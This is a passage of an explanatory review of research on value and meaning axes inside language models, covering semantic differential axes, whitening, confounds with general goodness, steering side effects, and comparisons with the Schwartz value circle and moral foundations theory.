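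The average for a word also includes the hidden states of the rest of the prompt, such as "Tell me about". Subtracting one anchor from another removes most of the prompt's contribution from the axis, but the vector of the word being scored still contains it. This shifts every word's score by roughly the same amount, so a score of zero can't be read as neutral.

The two designs differ in several ways at once:

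| | Input vectors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 (1B, 12B and 27B) | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Position in the model | Before the first layer | Layer 8 (3B), layer 40 (70B) |
| Vector for a word | One stored vector | Average over four prompts |
| Words and axes | 301 words, 28 axes | 360 words, 32 axes |
| Correlations with ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
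| Share of variance in the scores held by three components | 40 to 55 per cent | More than 70 per cent |

The higher correlations may come from using deeper layers, but the studies also used different words, axes and main models. Both studies tested Llama models, and since these did worse than Gemma on input vectors, the improvement is probably real for them. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the layers where preliminary tests showed the clearest semantic structure, so an auditor who picks a layer without such tests should expect somewhat less agreement. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results, and using the last token's hidden state instead of the average made little difference. The small Llama model did slightly better than the large one.

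Three components accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variance in the words' scores, but less of the variance among the axes themselves (over 45 per cent in the 3B model and over 33 per cent in the 70B model). This is probably because the word vectors are spread unevenly, so two axes that overlap only slightly can give similar scores. To compare the model's three dimensions with the survey's, Kozlowski and Boutyline used canonical correlation analysis, which rotates two sets of dimensions until they agree as closely as possible. All three dimensions matched well after rotation, but only good-bad clearly matched without it. Osgood's team had relied on a similar rotation, and here too the evidence is strongest for evaluation, the good-bad dimension.

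### Moving a word along one axis

Both studies also tested whether the overlap affects a model's answers. With "winter" as the word, the test on input vectors goes like this:

1. Ask the model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and begin its answer so that one of these two words should come next.
2. Divide the probability of "kind" by the combined probability of "kind" and "cruel". Do the same for the other nine anchor pairs and with the two words in the opposite order, and average the results.
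3. Move the input vector for "winter" along the ugly-beautiful axis, by a step 0.35 times as long as the vector itself. Then scale the vector back to its original length.
4. Ask the same questions again and see how far the probability has changed.

After the step towards "beautiful", the model also rates winter as kinder. A step of length $c$ along one axis necessarily changes the word's projection onto another by $c\rho$ before the rescaling, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the axes. With a step of 0.35 and a cosine of 0.3, the kind-cruel projection rises by about 0.1. The rating need not change, because the layers that produce it might not use that projection.

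The answers did change, and the off-target effect grew roughly in line with the cosine between the two axes. Between the most closely aligned axes, the effect averaged 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model and was smaller but still clear in the two larger models. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline show that a researcher can partly predict off-target effects before steering, from the angles between axes alone. Earlier work had mostly treated these effects as random interference, which arises because a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

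In the test on hidden states, the researchers moved words such as "piano" along every axis in both directions, by 0.33 times the length of the hidden state. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful" made it softer in the model's answers. They changed only the word's own tokens, which occur once in the question and once in the prepared beginning of the answer. They left the last token alone because changing it could have directly forced a particular next word. Again, the off-target effect grew with the cosine.

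All the effects were much weaker in the 70B Llama model. Moving a word towards "beautiful" changed its beauty rating much less than in the smaller model, and Kozlowski and Boutyline report roughly a tenfold difference in how far steering moved the two models. They conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general. This fits the data better than the idea that its axes are more independent, which the weaker off-target effects alone might suggest.

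The weak effects have two other possible explanations. First, the researchers changed the 70B model halfway through its layers and the 3B model less than a third of the way through. By halfway, later tokens may already have incorporated most of the information they use from "piano". Second, the effects may look small because they were measured in percentage points. If steering adds 0.5 to the log odds of an answer, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 62, but a probability of 98 per cent rises only to 98.8. For this reason, many effects in the smallest Qwen3 model looked close to zero in percentage points, but not when Kozlowski and Boutyline used log odds. They compared the two Llama models in percentage points, so part of the gap could be due to the larger model giving more confident answers.

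### The case for leaving the overlap in

People's ratings on kind-cruel, soft-hard and good-bad scales overlap, so overlap between the corresponding axes in a model isn't necessarily a failure of discriminant validity. A kindness axis unrelated to goodness would misrepresent how people use the word "kind". The cosines between the models' axes match the survey, which suggests that the models have learned the overlap from human language.

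The main alternative is *whitening*, a way of rescaling the space that makes directions more independent. It comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They point out that training does not settle which angles are the right ones. A model computes the probability of the next token from the dot product of its final vector $\lambda$ and the token's output vector $\gamma$. If we multiply every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$, then

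$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

The model's output stays the same, but the cosine between two directions generally does not. Using the ordinary cosine at the final layer, or any other measure of angle, therefore needs a separate justification. Park and colleagues require directions to be perpendicular if their concepts can vary independently, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". From this requirement and an extra assumption about how such concepts are distributed over the vocabulary, they derive the rule of multiplying each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

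In an invented example, token vectors have a standard deviation of 2 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The kind-cruel axis is (2, 1) and the soft-hard axis is (2, -1), so their cosine is (4 - 1)/5 = 0.6. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the axes into (1, 1) and (1, -1) and reduces their cosine to 0. The axes had overlapped on the first coordinate, where token vectors vary most, and whitening halves that coordinate.

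In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues found that the directions for most of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other after whitening. When they steered the model from male to female, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the capitalised "King" did not. Most of the 27 concepts were grammatical forms and pairs of languages, which can vary independently. It isn't obvious that kindness and goodness can, and Park and colleagues' principle doesn't require the directions for these two to be perpendicular. The study also covers only the final layer.

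Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline whitened the input vectors and repeated the comparison with the survey. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth. They argue that people's judgements draw on what the scales have in common, so an axis that leaves this out is a poorer measure of those judgements. Ordinary cosines predict both survey correlations and off-target effects, which is also a practical reason to use them, even if training does not single them out.

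*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives another reason to distrust angles measured after whitening. It applied the method to words for emotions and found joy nearly perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should have a negative cosine. Categories of random objects, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same pattern, and so did random, untrained vectors. In spaces with so many dimensions, whitening makes almost any two directions nearly perpendicular. So if a kind-cruel axis is perpendicular to a good-bad axis after whitening, that doesn't show that the model distinguishes kindness from goodness.

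### Kindness or general goodness?

Agreement with human ratings can't show whether an axis measures its named quality or only general goodness, because the ratings themselves overlap in the same way. Suppose people's ratings on kind-cruel correlate at 0.8 with their ratings on good-bad, and an axis labelled "kind-cruel" measures only general goodness, correlating at 0.7 with the good-bad ratings. If the axis's errors are unrelated to kindness, it will correlate with the kindness ratings at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. That is well within the range both studies found, so an auditor could validate the axis against a survey of 1,750 people and still be measuring general goodness. For the same reason, the 20 per cent drop after whitening doesn't show that the original axes measured the right quality. Removing general goodness would lower the agreement even if general goodness were a confound.

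Other work suggests that language models have such a broad dimension. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model support or oppose statements on topics such as abortion, and took the first principal component of its hidden states as an axis. Scores on this axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on an axis built from judgements of whether words are positive or negative, and at 0.995 with scores on one built from judgements of whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Steering along the first axis changed the model's judgements of news headlines and its answers to factual questions. The main effects appeared in all eight models tested.

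Alphabetical order has nothing to do with values, so the axis can't be measuring values alone. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it combines approval with agreement. They took the hidden states from the last token, just before the model answered "support" or "right", so the axis may largely reflect whether a favourable answer is coming. An auditor who builds a value axis from a model's answers could also capture this tendency to agree. Kozlowski and Boutyline build their axes from single words, without asking the model for a judgement. This should reduce the problem, but it doesn't remove the influence of general pleasantness.

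Directions that researchers label as moral can be just as broad. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared acceptable and unacceptable versions of sentences in 14 models. The direction from moral sentences had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction from separate normative sentences, and 0.62 to 0.88 even with the direction from descriptive sentences. The same problem affects directions for other traits. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits of AI agents, including persistence and deference, and found that all five mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or asked the user.

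### Removing the good-bad component

One way to test a kind-cruel axis is to subtract the part of it that points along good-bad. If $k$ is the kind-cruel axis and $g$ the good-bad axis, both of length one, the remainder is

$$k' = k - (k \cdot g)\,g$$

Suppose the cosine between the kind-cruel and good-bad axes is 0.6, and "holiday" and "nurse" both score 0.5 on kind-cruel. "Holiday" scores 0.7 on good-bad and "nurse" only 0.2. Subtracting the good-bad part of the kind-cruel axis leaves a remainder of length 0.8, so the new score is (0.5 - 0.6 × 0.7)/0.8 = 0.10 for "holiday" and (0.5 - 0.6 × 0.2)/0.8 = 0.48 for "nurse". The two words scored as equally kind on the original axis, but most of the score for "holiday" came from its being a good thing.

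The researcher then does the same with the survey, by using regression to remove the good-bad ratings from the kind-cruel ratings, and correlates what remains on each side. In the invented case of an axis that measures only goodness, nothing should remain and the correlation should be about zero. Suppose instead that the axis had correlated at 0.65 with the kindness ratings, with the other figures unchanged. The correlation with goodness held constant would be

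$$\frac{0.65 - 0.7 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.8^2)}} = 0.21$$

so the axis would capture some kindness beyond goodness, but much less than 0.65 suggests. Neither of the studies with Boutyline reports such a figure, though the survey and the axis scores contain everything needed to compute it.

Scores on two perpendicular axes can still be correlated, so after subtracting the good-bad direction from the kind-cruel axis, it is safer to remove the good-bad scores by regression as well. The good-bad anchors must also be different words from the kind-cruel anchors, or the subtraction will remove part of the intended contrast. Even then, it may remove some of what belongs to kindness, since being kind is one way of being good. A low correlation after the subtraction means that the axis adds little to a good-bad score, but the model may still have a concept of kindness.

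Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a comparison group of axes instead. Six probes for different kinds of moral content had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a matching set of probes for non-moral concepts. This shows that six probes built this way do not always overlap. But moral sentences are also more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the study lacks a control for emotion.

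Few ordinary words are kind but bad, or cruel but good, so researchers can instead write texts in which two qualities vary independently. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral. They wrote four versions of each, with between zero and four grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and mentioned an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People distinguished the qualities, and their ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

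Many models confused morality with grammar or price. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. On a grammar scale from -10 to 10, the model gave -3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages. The closed models in the study did not confuse morality with grammar, but some confused it with price, including GPT-5.4 nano, whose ratings of the two correlated at 0.46. The evidence on price is a little weaker, because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices rather than with people's answers to the same question.

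The effect went mainly from morality to grammar. The Qwen model's grammar ratings depended on both morality and grammar, while its moral ratings hardly depended on grammar and correlated at 0.97 with people's. Cho and colleagues found the same confusion inside the models, in axes built from differences in means. When they reversed each hidden state's component along the moral axis, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. Removing the component had not worked reliably, which suggests that the axis doesn't contain everything the models use to judge morality.

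Their moral axis had already passed an easier test of discriminant validity. Its scores did not correlate with human ratings, taken from Grand and colleagues' data, of the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. Those qualities are too remote from morality to reveal this kind of overlap. A useful test needs qualities that might plausibly overlap in the model with the one being measured, and pleasantness is only one of them. Cho and colleagues report that the sentiment of the sentences did not explain the overlap between morality and price, so an auditor who only removed the good-bad component could still miss that overlap.

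Subtracting the overlap between two directions is more useful for checking a score than for preventing off-target effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made steering vectors for five personality traits perpendicular to one another. Before this step, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model between low and high openness changed its openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and its neuroticism by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. With perpendicular vectors, the changes were still 2.9 and 3.0 points, and the text became less fluent. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) also removed the overlap between the directions for two behaviours, but steering towards one could still cause the other.

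These results limit what researchers can predict from the cosine between two axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline showed that more closely aligned axes have larger off-target effects, but not that perpendicular axes have none. The later layers may respond to directions other than those a researcher has built. In the personality study, the scoring may also contribute, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. It may rate a curious, open-minded answer as less anxious, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

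## Do value axes in a model reproduce the structure of human values?

People's ideas of kindness and goodness partly overlap, so the matching axes in a model should too. Psychological theories of values help researchers judge how much overlap to expect, because they predict which values go together and which conflict. Researchers can then compare a model's axes with the whole predicted pattern instead of judging each axis alone.

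Earlier work on morality in language models used a single axis. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski et al., 2022) described a "moral direction" that runs from things one shouldn't do to things one should. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) cites this as evidence that a model can order moral judgements in line with people's sense of right and wrong. But one axis can't show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty. An axis that ranked actions by how unpleasant they sound would also put both near the same end.

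### The Schwartz value circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people across cultures share ten basic values: achievement, power, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for the people close to you, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature.

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, as when a promotion serves both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when someone takes credit for a colleague's work and gains power at the expense of benevolence. Of the circle's four broad regions, self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity).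 According to *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a later version with 19 narrower values has broad support from questionnaires in many cultures, and people's scores on it are linked to their behaviour.

The circle comes from differences between people's questionnaire answers. People who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly and universalism lower. A study of axes inside one model compares directions built from texts instead of answers from many people, so its results won't necessarily match the circle.

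Matching the circle of values is a harder test than accuracy on one value. A benevolence axis can separate benevolent texts from others with 95 per cent accuracy just because the benevolent ones sound warmer. With 20 values there are 190 pairs, and the circle predicts how similar the axes in each pair should be. The axes would fail this test if they all measured warmth, because all 20 would look alike, or if each picked up a different quirk of the texts, because their similarities would follow no pattern. The test is less able to detect a confound that follows the circle. For instance, texts about benevolence and universalism both mention helping people, so their axes could be similar because of shared vocabulary.

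### Twenty vectors compared with the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (*Steering Geometry*, 2026) ran this test on steering vectors. They assembled 26,428 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that appeals to the value and an answer that doesn't. About 97 per cent came from an existing collection of arguments about public issues, which crowdworkers had labelled with values. The team turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used the supporting argument as the answer that appeals to the value, and had a language model write the other answer. The remaining items came from psychological questionnaires. The 20 values are Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity, which other researchers had added.

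For each value, the team sampled 200 items, built a steering vector from 90 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each vector and computed the cosine between every pair. For two values that are $k$ steps apart by the shorter way round the circle, the predicted similarity is

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

This gives a predicted similarity of 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and -1 for opposites. The equal steps of 18 degrees are a simplification, since the theory fixes the order of the values more firmly than the distances between them. The main score is therefore a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the 190 pairs by similarity. It is 1 if that order exactly matches the one the circle predicts, and about 0 if there is no relation.

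The team compared seven steering methods. Four start from the hidden states of the positive and negative answers:

- CAA (contrastive activation addition) uses the plain difference in means.
- SAS also takes a difference in means, but first passes the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.
- SphericalSteer rotates the hidden state towards the CAA direction instead of adding a vector.
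- ODESteer trains a classifier and moves the hidden state in small steps towards the positive side.

The other three work from the model's output. OPT adjusts a vector by trial and error until the positive answers become more likely and the negative ones less likely. BiPO does something similar and also trains the reversed vector to have the opposite effect. COLD-Steer estimates how the hidden states would shift after one training step on the positive answers.

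The table shows each method's rank correlation with the circle. The last two columns show by how many percentage points steering raised the share of questions on which the model chose the positive answer. "Raw hidden states" are averages over the positive answers, without subtracting the negative ones.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
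|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | -0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | -0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | -0.06 | -0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Raw hidden states | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | | |

In the Qwen base model, OPT steered about as well as SphericalSteer, but its vectors had almost no relation to the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the output-based methods find shortcuts. Many directions can make a model choose the positive answer, and the training does not favour one that reflects how the model represents the value. A vector made by averaging, by contrast, has to point from one group of texts to the other.

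The claim that both kinds of method steer equally well holds for Qwen but not for Llama, where the three best averaging methods gained more than twice as much as the output-based ones. ODESteer is the fairer comparison on Llama because it gained about as much as BiPO and COLD-Steer, and its vectors still matched the circle moderately well. SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer all rely on a difference in means, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

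Unreliability could explain the output-based results just as well as shortcuts do. If OPT produces a different vector each time it runs, its vectors won't match any theory. To test this, the team could optimise two vectors for the same value on separate examples and compute the cosine between them. A high cosine would mean that OPT consistently finds a direction unrelated to the circle, as the shortcut explanation suggests.

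### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models matched the circle better within each family. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 12 billion. Size mattered less across families. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 0.38, slightly below Qwen3.5 with 4 billion.

Small differences in this ranking mean little. Abootorabi and colleagues report two correlations for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B: 0.37 when they compare models and 0.50 when they compare methods. The model and method are the same in both cases, so something else caused the difference of 0.13, which is larger than the gap between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

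Every method did worse in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B, which matters for audits because the public mostly uses instruction-tuned models. But this compares only two versions of one model. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) found relations among ten Schwartz values in instruction-tuned models that were like those the theory predicts. They had each model answer 26,334 real users' questions to chatbots, once without special instructions and once when told to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Han and colleagues then computed a difference in means for each condition and extracted the direction the two differences shared.

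Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always erase the pattern. The results may differ because Han and colleagues used the models' own answers, while Abootorabi and colleagues used arguments written in advance. GPT-4o-mini's sorting of the answers could also have helped produce the pattern. If it tends to label an answer as universalism whenever it labels it as benevolence, the two vectors will average many of the same answers and come out similar.

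### How strong is a correlation of 0.51?

Even the best result, a correlation of 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank (0.51² = 0.26). A scatter plot of the 190 pairs in *Steering Geometry* shows a clear upward trend, but many pairs fall far from it, so an auditor couldn't safely infer the relation between two particular values from their positions on the circle.

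Human questionnaires also recover the circle only approximately, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target for a model. It would make more sense to compare the model's score with the score that people get. If correlations between people's questionnaire answers matched the 18-degree formula at 0.9, the model's 0.51 would be mediocre, but if they matched at 0.6, it would be close to human. *Steering Geometry* doesn't include the human score.

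The reported p-value for the correlation of 0.51 is below $10^{-13}$. The standard test used to calculate it treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, but the pairs are combinations of only 20 vectors, so a badly estimated vector for hedonism would distort 19 of them. A better test would shuffle the names of the 20 vectors thousands of times and count how often a shuffled set matches the circle at least as well as the real one.

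The main correlation, 0.51, would very probably pass a permutation test. Shuffled correlations should have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and 0.51 is seven times that. The standard test is usually too lenient when some values are generally more similar or dissimilar to the rest, but here every value on the circle has the same set of predicted similarities to the others. The exact p-value of $10^{-13}$ still isn't credible. If the 20 vectors differ mainly along one or two dimensions, close matches arise by chance far more often than that. Correlations near 0.2, which three of the four hidden-state methods produced in the instruction-tuned model, are much less secure.

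### Neutral answers in place of opposed ones

A predicted similarity of -1 means that opposite values should have opposite vectors. But each vector in this study runs from answers that don't appeal to a value to answers that do, so no vector contrasts two values, such as power and benevolence.

A language model wrote the negative answers under instructions to rebut the proposal, although Abootorabi and colleagues call these answers value-neutral. The model had to attack the proposal in one of six ways, such as questioning its cost, citing a case where it had failed, or disputing the value-based premise. So for every value, the positive answer supports a proposal and the negative answer opposes it. People also wrote most of the positive answers. All 20 vectors therefore probably share a large component that runs from opposition to support and from machine-written to human-written text.

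Subtracting the average vector is useful because it removes what all 20 vectors share, but it also changes what a negative cosine means. For example, if there are just two values, achievement at (3, 1) and benevolence at (3, -1), their cosine is 0.8, so they point in similar directions. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine is -1. A negative cosine after this step means that two values are less alike than most pairs, but they don't necessarily conflict in the model.

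Reblitz-Richardson shows that the choice of negative examples can strongly affect the cosines between probes. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, were nearly perpendicular when each had its own matched neutral sentences. When all six shared one set of 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53. A more direct test of the circle would use pairs in which both answers support the same proposal, one by appealing to benevolence and the other to power.

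The positive answers overlap too. The 25,517 items from the argument collection come from at most 9,324 arguments, so the average argument exemplifies nearly three values. If crowdworkers often labelled the same argument with two neighbouring values, the vectors for those values would be similar because they average similar texts. The circle would then partly reflect how people label arguments rather than how a model represents values.

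Abootorabi and colleagues checked this with a new sample that favoured arguments with a single label. Only about half of the sample qualified, because some values had too few such arguments. These are the rank correlations for the two methods with the best results:

| Sample | SAS, Qwen | CAA, Qwen | SAS, Llama | CAA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| New items, no overlap with the original | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
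| All texts paraphrased | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Single labels preferred | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

New items and paraphrased texts made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on the particular items or wording. Single labels lowered every figure. The team notes that the raw hidden states also matched the circle less well in that sample, and attributes the drop partly to the different mix of arguments. But the raw hidden states are averages over the same positive answers, so overlapping labels would inflate their score too. Some of the match with the circle probably comes from shared labels, and a sample with only single labels might lower it further. The output-based methods stayed close to zero throughout.

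### Steering one value and testing another

The circle also predicts how steering a model towards one value should affect the others. Steering towards achievement should make the model favour answers that appeal to power, but should have a much weaker or even opposite effect for universalism. For each method, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, which gives 380 combinations. They then subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change for each tested value.

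In the Llama model, the effects of the hidden-state methods mostly declined with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness on the circle and average effect ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 for these methods and was negative for the output-based methods. In Qwen, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for the hidden-state methods and from 0.08 to 0.20 for the output-based methods. Each correlation is based on only ten averages, one for each distance.

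Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering towards a value suppresses opposing ones, but subtracting the average effect makes it hard to tell whether this is true. Suppose steering towards benevolence raised accuracy by 12 points on universalism and by 4 on power, and the average increase was 8. The adjusted effects would be +4 and -4, so power would look suppressed even though the model had become better at choosing answers that appeal to power. This could easily happen here, because a vector that makes the model prefer support to rebuttal would raise accuracy on all 20 values.

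The team also asked what predicts well-ordered side effects. Across 14 combinations of method and model, their main measure of transfer had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match to the circle and 0.78 with plain steering success. With only 14 cases, that difference is negligible. On a second measure, based on Schwartz's broader groups, the correlation for the match to the circle was higher by 0.18, a clearer difference.

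### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory usually sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and disgust). Some versions add liberty, and a recent version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. In the theory, care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" ones, which hold groups together. A rival view is that all moral judgement is ultimately based on perceived harm.

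The theory doesn't specify angles, so its prediction is looser than Schwartz's. It predicts only that foundations in the same group should be more alike than foundations in different groups. Yu and colleagues point out that the grouping varies across cultures, so even this prediction is uncertain for people.

They built a direction for each of the five foundations in seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They started from published one-sentence descriptions of moral violations, such as a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway, and had GPT-5 mini write more to reach about 200 per foundation. As a control, they used a similar set of *social norm* violations, which break a convention without being immoral. Each foundation's direction is the average hidden state for its own violations minus the average for the social norm violations.

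Social norm violations are a better control than neutral text, because they also describe somebody breaking a rule. But the moral violations are still more severe, since mocking a disabled person is worse than breaking a dress code, so all five directions could partly measure how wrong an act is. Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone with a program that scores words as positive or negative, and found no consistent difference between the two sets. But the program scored descriptions of disloyalty as the most positive of all, which suggests that it responds to friendly words rather than to the acts described.

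To test the directions on natural language, they used Reddit posts that trained annotators had labelled with foundations. They kept only posts with a single, confident label and projected each post's hidden state onto the directions. In all seven base models and for all five foundations, posts with the relevant label scored higher on average than the baseline posts. So directions built from short artificial sentences carried over to everyday writing, even without instruction tuning.

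The separation is modest, however, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable". In the median base model, a randomly chosen authority post outscored a baseline post 61 per cent of the time, and a loyalty post did so 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team used the same posts to choose the layer with the best separation for each model and foundation. In the smaller Llama base model, a third of the layers ranked the posts the wrong way round.

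The team also compared the foundations with one another. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. Even at the best layer, the two kinds of post differed by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. The foundations thus fell roughly into three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together. This doesn't match the theory's two groups. It also counts against the claim that the models have five distinct moral dimensions, but it doesn't support a single dimension of harm either.

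Instruction tuning affected the models differently. It weakened the separation for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but strengthened it for care in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral. Abootorabi and colleagues found their drop in a Qwen model, so it may not be typical of other model families.

People who care more about individualizing moral foundations tend to value universalism and benevolence, while those who care more about binding ones tend to value tradition and conformity. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models from authority, a binding foundation, towards care, an individualizing one, and gave them a short Schwartz questionnaire. Across six scores per model, 76 per cent of the changes went in the direction expected from the pattern in people. These 84 results are weaker evidence than 84 independent ones would be, because two of the six scores combine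 others and the questionnaire measures each value relative to the model's average answer, so a rise in some values forces a fall in others. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the expected direction.

### A test with only ten possible outcomes

Reblitz-Richardson compared probes for six foundations, including liberty, in three OLMo models and also did not find the individualizing and binding groups. Care and sanctity clustered together most often, in 10 of the 16 layers of the smallest model, whereas they stood apart in Yu and colleagues' results.

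Neither study can rule out the predicted groups. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted division would rank first by chance one time in ten, and no result could reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Yu and colleagues would have to divide five foundations into a pair and a trio, which also gives ten possibilities. In Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, the predicted division never ranked above fourth.

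Abootorabi and colleagues did find a small difference in the predicted direction when they repeated their comparison with six moral foundations. With the hidden-state methods, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within the groups than between them. This test has the same limitation, because they compared care and equality with the other four foundations. There are only 15 ways to pick two foundations out of six, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.067. They also counted proportionality as a binding foundation, following a newer version of the theory. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in most of Yu and colleagues' models, so this change may have made the predicted groups easier to find.

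A different check gives more reason to doubt the directions themselves. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt them in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the published descriptions of violations, using differences in means, and compared them with directions built from the original sentences. The cosine between the two versions of the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, lower than the average of about 0.41 between directions for *different* foundations built from the original sentences.

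A psychologist would read this as poor convergent and discriminant validity, because the source of the texts affected the directions more than the foundation did. The comparison is biased toward this result, since averaging five descriptions per foundation is noisy, which lowers the cosines between datasets, and a shared set of neutral sentences raises the cosines within each dataset. Still, all the cosines between datasets are positive and well above what random directions would give, so the two versions have something in common, though it may be only a general signal that the text is about morality.

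### Relations specific to a model

A model's values could be consistently related to one another in a pattern that differs from the human one. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, looked for such relations in the answers of two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model questionnaire items about 17 values while it played 100 characters, and varied its hidden states by amplifying one of 25 features from a sparse autoencoder. They then ran an algorithm on the answers to draw a graph of which values influence which.

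For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory. They tested both graphs on 25 new characters and new questions. When one value changed, they counted how often the values that a graph said should follow also changed, and how often the others did:

| Model and source of the change | Own graph: expected to change | Own graph: others | Schwartz-based graph: expected to change | Schwartz-based graph: others |
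|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new character | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, amplified feature | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, new character | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, amplified feature | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Each model's own graph was better than the Schwartz-based graph at predicting which values would change. With the Schwartz-based graph, the values expected to change did so less often than the others in all four rows. The models' own graphs were still far from precise, since about half of the values expected to stay the same also changed.

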